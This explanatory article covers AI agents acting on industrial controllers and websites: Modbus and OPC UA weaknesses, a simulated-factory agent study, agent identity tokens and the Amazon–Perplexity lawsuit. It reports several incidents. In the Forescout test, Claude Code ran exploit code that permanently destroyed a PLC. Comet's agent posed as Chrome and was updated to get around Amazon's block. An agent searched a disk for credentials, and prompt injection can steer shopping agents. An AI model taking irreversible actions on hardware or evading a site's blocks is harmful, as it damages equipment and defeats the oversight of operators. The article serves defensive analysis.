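Many industrial controllers carry out a command from anyone who can reach them over the network. AWS, by contrast, checked the permissions of Kiro's operator, although it had granted too many. Agents have begun to use the protocols that these controllers accept, so far mostly in laboratories. A wrong command can spoil a batch, wreck a machine or injure someone. Unlike PocketOS's database, which was recovered, a burnt-out motor has to be repaired or replaced.

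### The control loop

A PLC repeats a cycle called a scan, which often takes only a few milliseconds. In each scan, it reads its sensors, runs its control program, and sends new commands to motors, valves and heaters. The machinery responds, and the next scan starts from the new readings.

Suppose a food plant keeps a tank of hot rinse water. An operator enters the target temperature, called the set point, which is normally 60 °C. On each scan, the PLC compares the set point with the thermometer reading and switches the heater on or off. An agent that can change the set point doesn't need to know how to run the heater, because the PLC controls it. But if the agent enters a wrong set point, the PLC will heat the water toward that temperature too.

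### One Modbus message

Modbus, which dates from 1979, is a simple and widely used protocol for reading and changing such numbers. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) divides a device's data into tables. Settings a caller can change are usually in holding registers, which each contain a whole number from 0 to 65,535.

Suppose the tank's set point is in register 2, in tenths of a degree, so that 600 means 60.0 °C. To raise it to 65 °C over an ordinary network, the operator's computer sends twelve bytes:

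| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 1, 0, 6 | A number for matching the reply to the request, a code for Modbus, and the count of bytes that follow |
| Unit | 1 | Which device behind this network address should receive the message |
| Function | 6 | Write one register |
| Register | 1 | Register 2, because messages count registers from zero |
| Value | 650 | 65.0 °C |

The device checks that it supports the function, that the register exists, and that the value is allowed. The last check never fails, because for this function the specification allows every value the two bytes can hold, from 0 to 65,535. Any sensible temperature limit has to come from the device's own program. The device then stores the number and sends back a copy of the request, which confirms that the register changed but not that the water is getting warmer.

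Modbus also lets each manufacturer decide what a register means. A person can look this up in a manual, and a fixed program contains register numbers that engineers have tested. An agent may work out the registers while it runs, and it can easily make mistakes. Modbus addresses start at 0, so an agent that uses address 2 for register 2 changes register 3 instead. An agent setting a temperature of 65 °C might assume the register uses hundredths of a degree when it uses tenths. It would then write 6500, which the machine would read as 650 °C.

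None of the fields in a Modbus message identifies the sender, and the unit field identifies only the recipient. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) makes access control optional. With it, a device accepts connections only from approved network addresses. Without it, the device accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. That was reasonable when Modbus ran on a cable inside the plant, because anyone who could connect to the cable had already been let into the plant.

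This is an extreme form of ambient authority, since permission comes from a computer's place on the network. If an agent runs on an approved computer, the controller cannot distinguish its messages from those of the operator or other programs on that computer. An investigator who finds a wrong set point may learn which computer sent it, but not who or what was using the computer.

Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) defines a secure version of the protocol. This version leaves the message unchanged but sends it over an encrypted connection, for which both sides need certificates. The caller's certificate can include a role, such as "Operator", and the device can check each time whether that role permits the request. According to OT Security Notes (2026), few plants have adopted it because of the limitations of older devices.

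### Users and methods in OPC UA

OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol, has some features that Modbus lacks. A client opens a session and sends the server the identity of the user it is acting for. The OPC Foundation's *UserIdentityToken parameters* lists several ways to do this, including a password, a certificate, and a token from another service. The server then assigns roles to the session. In the OPC Foundation's *Well Known Roles*, an Observer can read live and historical data, while an Operator can also change some values and call some methods.

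A method is a named operation that the server carries out, such as loading a plate into a machine. With Modbus, a client might have to write several registers in the right order to do the same. An engineer who writes a method can include checks, such as confirming that the machine is empty before loading another plate. The agent can then choose among operations that make sense to the plant's engineers, without having to work out which numbers to write.

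Roles can depend on the connecting application as well as the user, so a plant could give an agent only the Observer role even when the agent works for someone with the Operator role. But the OPC Foundation's *Roles* lets servers implement all, part or none of this system, and a session can also be anonymous. Even a complete implementation has the same weakness as Gmail's scopes, because a role does not describe a task, and an agent allowed to load a plate once is usually allowed to load it two hundred times.

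### Regular calls and irregular callers

Engineers design control systems around predictable timing. A fixed program might read a temperature every second and write a new value at a known point in the cycle, and some controllers stop a machine if an expected message doesn't arrive in time. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes conventional automation as driven by rules in a closed and fully predictable environment. Such automation is reliable under those conditions, but people have to reprogram it when the product or the equipment changes. Agents appeal to manufacturers because agents might adapt to these changes without being reprogrammed.

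A language model's response times vary, and the model may choose a different action when given the same readings twice. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (computers that monitor or control physical equipment), especially if it takes an active part in control.

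The usual solution is to keep the model out of the fast control loop. The agent chooses a set point or calls a method, and the PLC handles everything that has to happen within milliseconds. But the readings the agent relied on may still be out of date by the time its command arrives.

### Agents in a simulated factory

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Köhle, Anicic and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tested how well agents can run a small factory. They built a software simulation of a real demonstration line that puts up to five wooden blocks on a plate. A six-sided conveyor carries the plates between modules that dispense plates, insert blocks, inspect the result, remove faulty blocks and deliver the finished product.

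Each module had an OPC UA server with methods such as "insert" and "inspect". An MCP server presented these methods to the agents as tools. When an agent called a tool, the MCP server called the matching method, and the simulated module carried it out. The agents used Gemma 4, a fairly small open model that the researchers ran on their own computer to avoid unpredictable network delays.

The study compared three arrangements of agents. In the first, a coordinating agent ran the conveyor and delegated work to an agent for each module. In the second, the module agents passed work directly to one another. In the third, a single agent controlled everything. Each arrangement attempted each of nine tasks ten times.

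| Task | Coordinator | Peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with one order each | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One module has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A module reports inserting blocks but doesn't | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports moving a plate but doesn't | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Average over all nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

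The last three faults are hard for a fixed program because they produce no error message. Unless an engineer anticipated the fault, a program that trusts the reply "success" carries on. The best argument in the experiment for using agents is that they often noticed that the inspection results didn't match the replies and switched to another module or route, although nobody had programmed them to handle these faults.

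The failures are just as relevant to safety. In most runs with defective blocks, the coordinator kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection without trying the other assembly module. These runs timed out after an average of 17.5 minutes. Even its two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, when a caller that already knew which blocks were defective would have needed only 18. Such a loop wastes only time and computing power in a simulation, but on a real production line it could also waste materials and wear out the machinery, even if every command was permitted.

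The delays were also long compared with a PLC's scan time. The coordinator completed the simplest order with 18 calls in an average of 71 seconds, or about four seconds per call. A PLC with a ten-millisecond scan would run about 400 scans in four seconds. When the module agents worked as peers, they took an average of 196 seconds for the same order (standard deviation 93 seconds), partly because they had to share one graphics processor.

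The agents' solve rates depend on help from ordinary code. Before each model call, a program removed any tool that was physically impossible to use at that moment, such as one for inspecting a plate that wasn't in the module. Another program gave the model an up-to-date description of the factory. Without that description, the single agent's average fell from 93% to 88%. The experiment therefore shows how often agents finish an order within strong limits, but not how often they would send a harmful command without those limits.

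Köhle and colleagues did not test on physical machines, where sensor noise and network delays would make the work harder. They also suggest a more cautious use, in which agents write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer reviews it before it runs on real equipment. The plant would then run a fixed program again, with predictable timing, but would lose the agents' ability to respond to unforeseen faults.

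### The controller that Forescout destroyed

In September 2026 the security company Forescout described a test with Claude that permanently disabled a real PLC. Its researchers were working on their own equipment to find out how much AI would help them develop an attack. They already had a working attack on one WAGO controller and wanted to adapt it to a similar model.

The researchers chose the target and gave Claude Code the existing attack, a copy of the second controller's built-in software, and access to the controller itself. Claude analyzed the software, wrote test programs, ran them on the controller, and worked out why the early versions failed. It also followed many false leads, and a researcher steered it away from them, helped it interpret the software, and switched to a more capable Claude model. The final stage took eight and a half hours, spread over several days, and cost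 $535.74 in model usage. The adapted attack worked, and the controller survived it.

Afterward, the researchers started a new session and asked Claude to help turn the attack into a tool for controlling the device remotely. Claude wrote and ran increasingly complex programs on the controller, which could not be repaired after one of them overwrote part of its permanent memory.

Claude destroyed the device by accident, but the researchers had asked it to run experimental attack code on hardware where damage could not be undone. A person could have made the same mistake. Forescout acknowledges that, for now, the same researcher might have adapted the original attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working.

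Forescout concludes that "an authorized agent taking the wrong action" is a more immediate danger than an agent that decides by itself to attack a controller. That is plausible, but this test is only indirect evidence for it, because Claude's program bypassed the controller's normal interface. An agent that sends set points over Modbus would not ordinarily be able to overwrite the controller's software. Both situations do involve trial and error, however. A coding agent can run a program, see it fail and try again, which works well only if the failures aren't permanent.

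### How much harm is on record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an agent deployed by a plant's operator damaging equipment or injuring anyone by sending industrial commands. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few agents seem to have had the opportunity to send such commands. According to CISA, companies typically use language models in their business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant, while the AI closer to the machinery is mostly predictive models that detect faults or forecast maintenance. Companies may also choose not to disclose accidents.

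Incident databases can give a different impression because they can include deliberate tests. The OECD collection that covers PocketOS also has an entry on Forescout's experiment, *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The title makes clear that it was a test, but a simple count of entries about damaged machinery would include this controller, which its owners were attacking on purpose.

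*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do when told to cause harm. It gave them network access to commercial PLCs that controlled simulated processes. The agents caused and sustained the assigned harmful condition in 75 of 240 attempts (31.3%). This measures their ability to attack, so it doesn't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would make a dangerous mistake.

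Attackers have damaged industrial equipment, but not necessarily with AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers are held back mainly by not understanding the physical process. Whoever destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food plant, for example, understood refrigeration. The article also cites Cato Networks, which counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read Modbus registers between September and November 2025. All the write attempts came from a single machine.

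AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. Forkast, which covered a security advisory, warns that any controller exposed to the internet is vulnerable to AI-assisted reconnaissance. The advisory recommends the traditional steps of finding every exposed controller, disconnecting it from the internet, and installing the available patches. These steps also help against an operator's own misdirected agent if it runs outside the plant, but not if it runs on a computer the controllers already trust.

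### What each safeguard would catch

Suppose the operator of the rinse tank asks an agent to raise the temperature from 60 to 65 °C. The agent should write 650 to register 2. The plant requires the set point to stay between 55 and 75 °C, and it can install three kinds of safeguard.

A read-only gateway sits between the agent and the controllers. It forwards requests to read registers and drops requests to write them, which is easy because every Modbus message contains a function code that identifies the operation. The agent can then monitor the tank and recommend 65 °C, but the operator has to enter the number. CISA and its partners prefer a stricter design, in which the plant sends data to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back to the plant.

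A limit on set points lets the agent write to the register but blocks values below 550 or above 750. If the limit is in the PLC's program, it applies to every caller. If it is only in the agent's MCP server, an agent that also has a command shell on the same network could bypass it by sending its own Modbus message, much as the agent at PocketOS used a web request instead of Railway's restricted tools.

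A hardware interlock is a physical mechanism that stops a machine in a dangerous condition, whatever commands the machine receives. Here it could be a second thermostat, with its own sensor, that cuts the heater's power at 90 °C. It has no network connection, so no message can switch it off. A safety check in the PLC's software offers less protection, because an attacker who takes over the PLC may be able to change the check. In earlier research, Forescout described how such an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge.

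The table shows what each safeguard would do on its own.

| What goes wrong | Read-only gateway | Limit of 55–75 °C | Cut-out at 90 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the wrong scale and writes 6500, or 650 °C | Blocks it | Blocks it | Lets the water reach 90 °C, then cuts the power |
| The agent swaps two digits and writes 560, or 56 °C | Blocks it | Allows it | Never trips |
| The agent writes 650 to register 3, which sets the pump's speed | Blocks it | Allows it, unless register 3 has its own limit | Never trips |
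| The agent correctly writes 650, but the main thermometer is stuck at 58 °C | Blocks the write, but the water can still overheat at the old set point | Allows it | Cuts the power at 90 °C |

The gateway blocks every write, right or wrong, but the operator could still copy a bad recommendation from the agent. The limit stops the most extreme errors and keeps most of the agent's usefulness. It would still allow 56 °C, because somebody might want that temperature on another day. A person asked to approve the change might notice the swapped digits if the request showed the temperature and not just the register's contents.

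The interlock protects the heater and the people near it, but not the product. Water at 89 °C could ruin whatever it rinses without tripping the cut-out, and water at 56 °C might not clean properly. An interlock also has to suit the danger. Cutting the power makes a heater safe, but switching off a cooling pump could let equipment overheat.

Neither the limit nor the interlock stops an agent from sending permitted values too often. An agent stuck in a loop like the coordinator's could switch the set point between 55 and 75 °C every few seconds. Each value would be within the limit, and the water would never get near 90 °C, but the switching could wear out the heater's controls. The plant would also need a limit on how often the set point may change.

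The agencies' guidance covers several of these gaps. It advises operators to define safe operating bounds, watch for unusual behavior within them, and return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly. For the tank, that could mean going back to 60 °C and ignoring the agent until someone has investigated. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Classic Modbus cannot do this by itself, so a gateway would have to keep the record.

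The agencies are stricter about safety. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also want people involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. An agent could therefore suggest a set point, but it should not decide when the cut-out trips or whether to bypass it. Plants are not required to follow the guidance.

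## Websites and logged-in sessions: Amazon against Perplexity

Unlike a Modbus controller, which cannot identify the sender of a command, an online shop can usually identify the customer account behind a request, but it may not be able to detect whether the customer or an agent is using the account. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. The companies disagree about whether the agent must identify itself to Amazon and whether Amazon may refuse to serve it.

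### How a site recognizes a returning customer

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, treats every request as separate, so an online shop needs a way to connect a customer's requests after she logs in.

1. Alice types her email address and password on Amazon's login page.
2. Amazon checks them, generates a long random string, and records that the string belongs to her account.
3. Amazon sends the string to her browser as a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores for that site.
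4. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to Amazon. Amazon looks up the string and shows Alice her own basket, addresses and orders without asking for her password again.

A session cookie is a bearer token that, unlike an OAuth grant, does not specify an application or scopes. Software that has the cookie can therefore do almost anything Alice can do on the site, except where Amazon asks for the password again.

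An agent in Alice's browser acts through this same session. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organizations in support of Perplexity, divides Comet into three parts. The browser runs on the user's computer and exchanges pages with Amazon. The agent, called the Assistant, also runs there and reads the page on the screen. Perplexity's servers run the AI systems that choose the next action. If Alice asks for a kettle, the Assistant sends her request and information about the page to Perplexity, which replies with an action. The browser carries out that action on Amazon's site, using Alice's cookie and her usual internet address.

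Browsers also describe themselves in a line of text called the user-agent string, which normally gives the browser's name and version. Comet could mention its agent there. Without such a notice, the agent is impersonating Alice, but nothing forces a browser to send an accurate string.

A site can still look for signs of automation, such as unusually fast or regular clicks. Amazon detected Comet's agent in August 2025. But such methods can also flag people who use unusual software, including the screen readers that blind customers depend on.

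### What a shop infers from a visit

Online shops design their pages for people and draw several conclusions from what a visitor does:

- The customer has seen the warnings, for example that a subscription renews every month.
- She has seen the terms of sale and accepts them by placing the order.
- She means each click, so "Buy now" shows that she wants this item at this price.
- The products she looks at show what interests her, which helps the shop recommend others and sell advertising.

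People also skip warnings and click on the wrong thing, so these conclusions were never fully reliable. But when Alice placed the order herself, the warning was at least on her screen. If her agent places it while she does something else, the warning may reach only the model, which may not mention it to her. The agent can also click on something because it misread the page or because a product review contained a prompt injection.

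Amazon has money at stake in the last item on the list. Perplexity argued in court that Amazon is more worried about customers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, FindLaw reports. Amazon disputed this and said its concern was a "degraded shopping experience". Both concerns could be real, since an agent that ignores recommendations may miss a useful product as well as an advertisement.

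### What Amazon alleged

Amazon's lawyer gave the company's version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter he sent to Perplexity's chief executive four days before the suit. According to the letter, in November 2024, before Comet existed, Perplexity was buying goods for its users through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made returns difficult. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

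In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent working inside customers' accounts, in a browser that presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon told Perplexity that the site's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Kaba writes that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

The letter is one side's account, but its central fact seems undisputed. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). The letter's evidence of harm is weaker. It cites published research on ways to trick Comet into leaking data, but names no Amazon customer who lost data or received the wrong goods because of the agent.

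### The claims and the rulings

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under two laws against computer intrusion. In the complaint, as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. California's equivalent defines access more broadly and also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed.

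On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is ongoing. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of the store. Search Engine Journal quotes her finding that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

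Chesney had relied on a 2016 precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power gathered people's social media accounts on one page and used their Facebook data, with their consent, to send promotional messages. Facebook told Power to stop, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit canceled Chesney's injunction without overruling *Power Ventures*. It reasoned that the earlier case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed whether that access was authorized. In Comet's case, the judges doubted that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their view that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's,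 so it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judges reached the same result under California law.

They also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, as Amazon's reading implied, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be helping Perplexity commit a crime. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the court found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and thought that if the Assistant shopped badly, customers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use.

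The decision covers only access under the two computer-crime laws, on the evidence so far, and the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether a company with more control over its agent could count as the one gaining access. That question matters for the many agents, including ChatGPT's, that browse from a computer run by their provider. If Alice gave two agents the same request and saw the same result, the law might still treat one purchase as her visit to Amazon and the other as the provider's.

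Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Evidence that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly would undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. As of December 2026 there appears to be no public decision on the new complaint, so no court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

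A footnote in the August ruling pointed toward contract law, noting that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But the people who clearly agreed to those terms are Amazon's customers. Wu writes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who direct agents in violation of its rules, and that nothing in the court record suggests it has done so to any Comet user. If Amazon enforced its terms this way, it would lose a customer with each account it closed.

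### Whose consent counts

Amazon's best argument is that Alice can give permission only for what is hers. She can ask a friend to shop for her, but the shop can still turn the friend away. Amazon runs the servers, handles the returns and investigates fraud, so it has reason to care what software operates its customers' accounts. Suppose researchers discover that a malicious web page can take over Comet's agent. If Comet identified its sessions, Amazon could suspend purchases from them until Perplexity fixed the flaw. Otherwise it would have to let all the purchases through or guess which customers are affected. Amazon also told Bloomberg that food delivery apps respect restaurants' decisions about whether to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same.

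Perplexity's best argument is that Alice is entitled to enter her own account with the browser of her choice. Amazon never had to approve Safari, or the password managers that fill in forms and the screen readers that present pages in ways the designers did not plan. An agent does much more than a password manager or screen reader, but it still acts at the user's request and with access she already has. EFF argues that if a site's objection were enough to make a visit unauthorized, any site could use a criminal law to forbid tools like these. It also argues that most of Amazon's pages are public, so no permission is necessary to read them. That is true of product pages but not of the purchase, which happens behind the login.

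Wu proposes a compromise based on the law of human agents, such as employees and brokers. A court would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's authorization, wherever the software runs. The presumption would fail if the agent's provider used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. This is more sensible than a rule that depends on the location of a computer. Amazon would have trouble applying it, though, because it sees the agent's requests but not what Alice asked for. The presumption also depends on the provider's loyalty to Alice and not on the agent's competence, so an agent that bought the wrong kettle by mistake would still be presumed authorized.

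### Whether the agent must disclose itself

A right to use an agent does not automatically include a right to hide it. Alice's friend may be free to shop for her and still have to give his own name when asked. Equally, a duty to disclose an agent doesn't by itself give the shop a right to refuse it. The two questions allow four combinations:

| | Agent must identify itself | Agent may stay unidentified |
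|---|---|---|
| **Site may refuse agents** | Amazon's position | Amazon may refuse, but has to detect agents itself |
| **User's permission is enough** | Amazon must serve the agent, but can add warnings or ask the user to confirm | Closest to how Comet has operated |

The Ninth Circuit did not choose among the four combinations, because it went no further after deciding who accessed the computers. The lower left combination deserves more attention than either company has reason to give it. Under it, Amazon could not ban Alice's choice of software, but it could fix some of the assumptions built into its pages, for example by sending the renewal warning to her phone when an agent is placing the order.

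Wu defends Comet's alleged disguise by arguing that it only kept users' tasks running after Amazon had blocked the tool. That argument may be enough to show that the disguise wasn't hacking, but it is a less convincing reason to let agents pass as people, because the disguise also deprives Amazon of information it could use to protect the customer.

There are also good reasons for some automated visitors to stay anonymous. EFF points to ProPublica journalists who tested Amazon's product rankings with a program that simulated a shopper without a Prime membership. They found that Amazon's algorithm hid the best deals from many customers. If the program had been required to identify itself as automated, Amazon could have shown it different results.

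### Signed web requests

A user-agent string is a poor form of identification because anyone can copy it. If Amazon admitted agents whose string contained "Comet", any other program could add the word to its own string. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google have been developing as an internet standard, identifies agents by a cryptographic signature instead.

The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its website. For each request, its software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the name of the site and an expiry time. The request carries the signature and the address of the public key. The site fetches that key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced the signature, and it fails at any other site because the signed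 statement includes the site's name.

The signature proves which operator's key signed the request, but not whose account the agent is using or what the user asked for. A delegation token for an API can identify both the user and the agent. The basic version of the signature also doesn't have to cover the body of the request, where a web form puts the contents of an order.

The method works better for agents that run on a company's servers than for Comet. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of the browser, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign requests from other software. Perplexity could give each copy its own key or have its servers sign each request, but either would take more work.

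### Signed purchases

Agent payment protocols add signatures to the purchase. In the September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the signed statements are called mandates. A cart mandate records the exact goods and price. An intent mandate records what the user wants, for use when she will not be there to approve the cart. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

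Suppose Alice asks an agent for a quiet kettle that costs at most $50 and arrives by Friday. The agent runs on its provider's servers and uses both systems at a shop that supports them.

1. The agent searches the shop and signs its requests with Web Bot Auth.
2. It picks a kettle for $46. The shop signs a cart that lists the kettle, the total price and delivery on Thursday.
3. Alice's phone shows her the cart. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs her approval with a key stored on the device.
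4. The payment mandate goes to her bank with the request for $46. The bank can check that her approval matches this payment, and then decides whether to pay.

| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent operator's, on each web request | The holder of the operator's key signed a recent request to this shop | That Alice asked for anything, or that the agent is working properly |
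| Shop's, on the cart | The shop offered this kettle at this price | That the kettle is quiet, or that the cart fits Alice's request |
| Alice's, on the cart and payment | Somebody who could unlock her phone approved these exact terms | That she read them, or knew about better offers |

If the shop raised the price to $56 after Alice approved the purchase, her signature would no longer match and the bank could refuse the payment. But if a seller hid text in its product page that made the agent choose a noisy kettle, all three signatures would still be valid. Alice might notice when she sees the cart, but only if she knows something about that kettle.

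She has less protection if she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep. She signs an intent mandate in advance, with the description, the $50 limit and the deadline. Ordinary code can check the price and the date, but whether the kettle counts as quiet still depends on the model. The signed mandate helps mainly in a later dispute, because it records what she asked for.

### Who uses them

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025, and Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for many websites, can check such signatures. Amazon's cloud division added support in autumn 2025, both for customers who run agents and for customers who want to check agents' signatures. The division thus sells a way for agents to identify themselves, which another part of Amazon has accused Perplexity of refusing to do, though that dispute concerns a user-agent string rather than a signature.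 Visa has based a protocol for shopping agents on the same type of signature.

Google announced AP2 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, but the announcement is not evidence that the partners' customers are buying this way. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe built a separate standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The shop remains the seller and receives a payment token limited to that shop and a maximum amount. This solves part of the same problem without requiring the user to sign the cart. Wu also cites Shopify, whose "Agentic Storefronts" let agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems.

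### Shutting out rivals

The main objection to identification is that a large site will use it to exclude competitors. Amazon has given critics some grounds for this objection. According to SCC Online, Amazon told the court that an identifying string would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to send one. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites. EFF argues that companies have tried for decades to use the CFAA against price comparison tools, and agents could make such comparisons much easier.

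In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. When it launched Muse, Meta had said the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon was able to block Muse even though, by Amazon's account, the agent doesn't identify itself, so anonymity gives a rival only limited protection.

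A valid signature may not be enough to get a small developer's agent into a shop's site, because the shop learns little from the signature of a company it doesn't know. Shops will probably rely on lists of approved agents, so Cloudflare and other firms that filter traffic for thousands of sites could end up deciding which new agents get into those sites.

An agent could instead disclose that it is an agent without naming the company behind it. The shop could then show its warnings to the user or require her approval, but it could not single out Perplexity or Meta. It would also lose the ability to suspend one faulty product, which was the best reason for wanting names. The shop could still refuse every outside agent while admitting its own, unless competition law or a new rule on access prevented it.

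## Proposal: an identity for the agent, separate from the user's

When Comet's agent shops on Amazon, it uses the customer's session, so Amazon has to guess whether the customer or the agent placed the order. Companies have the same problem with their own agents. Kiro worked with an engineer's permissions, and a coding agent in Alice's shell makes every request under her account. Many security specialists want to give the agent its own identity and record both the agent and the user whenever it acts for someone.

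NIST calls for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates them. It warns that people are instead handing agents their personal and company logins, and compares this to the password sharing that security staff have discouraged for as long as passwords have existed.

### One request with two possible tokens

Suppose Alice asks an assistant at her company to file her travel expenses. On Tuesday afternoon the expenses service receives a request to change the bank account for her refunds. The request carries a token signed by an authorization server, the part of an OAuth system that issues tokens. Decoded, the token might look like this:

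```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://expenses.example.com",
  "scope": "expenses.write",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The token's fields give the issuer, the subject (the user whose permissions apply), the service that should accept the token, the scope, and the expiry time. The service checks the signature and logs that Alice changed her bank details, even if the assistant sent the request while impersonating her.

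A second token adds one field, the actor:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://expenses.example.com",
  "scope": "expenses.write",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

This is delegation. The request still uses Alice's permissions, but the service can log that the expense assistant made it on her behalf.

| Question for an investigator | Token with Alice only | Token with Alice and the assistant |
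|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions did the request use? | Alice's | Alice's |
| Who sent it? | Alice, an agent or a thief | The assistant, unless somebody stole its token |
| Did Alice ask for the change? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did a stranger's text steer the assistant? | Unknown | Unknown, but the investigator knows which agent's records to read |

Many real tokens fall between the two, because they also include a client ID for the application that obtained them. Gmail could use this ID to distinguish gog's requests from another mail program's. But gog has the same client ID whether Alice or an agent types the command.

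The second token is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can pass as the assistant. An extension called DPoP makes this harder by having the assistant keep a private key and sign a short proof with it for every request. A copied token is useless without the key. DPoP would help less against an agent like the one at PocketOS, which searched the disk for credentials, if the key were in a file the agent could read.

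### How both names get into the token

The actor field comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from January 2020 also known as RFC 8693. Its authors wrote it before today's agents existed, mainly for services that call other services on a user's behalf. In Alice's case, the exchange could work as follows:

1. Alice logs in, and the assistant receives a token that represents her.
2. The assistant also has a token that represents itself.
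3. It sends both to the authorization server and asks for a token for the expenses service.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Alice. Her token can help by listing who may, in a field called `may_act`.
5. The server issues the new token, with Alice as the subject and the assistant as the actor.

The standard also permits impersonation. The assistant's own token is optional in step 3, and without it the server may issue another token that identifies only Alice. The standard leaves the decision in step 4 to each server's policy, so the server need not prompt Alice for approval. For example, her employer might already have approved the assistant for the whole finance department.

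In a 2025 draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, the application names the agent earlier, when it sends Alice's browser to the consent screen, so the screen can show her which agent is requesting access. The agent then has to authenticate as itself before the server issues a token that names both Alice and the agent.

### Who vouches for the agent

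A name in a token is only as reliable as the check used to verify it. The main designs differ in who does that check and how much the checker can know about the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025), an early and influential proposal, extends OpenID Connect, the login standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons. OpenID Connect already provides an ID token for the user. The proposal adds an ID token for the agent, which can describe its capabilities and limits, and a delegation token, which links the user to the agent and records what the user has authorized. A service can check all three. Canceling the delegation ends the agent's right to act for the user without affecting the user's own account. The proposal is still a research design, and an agent could use the new tokens only with services that had adopted them.

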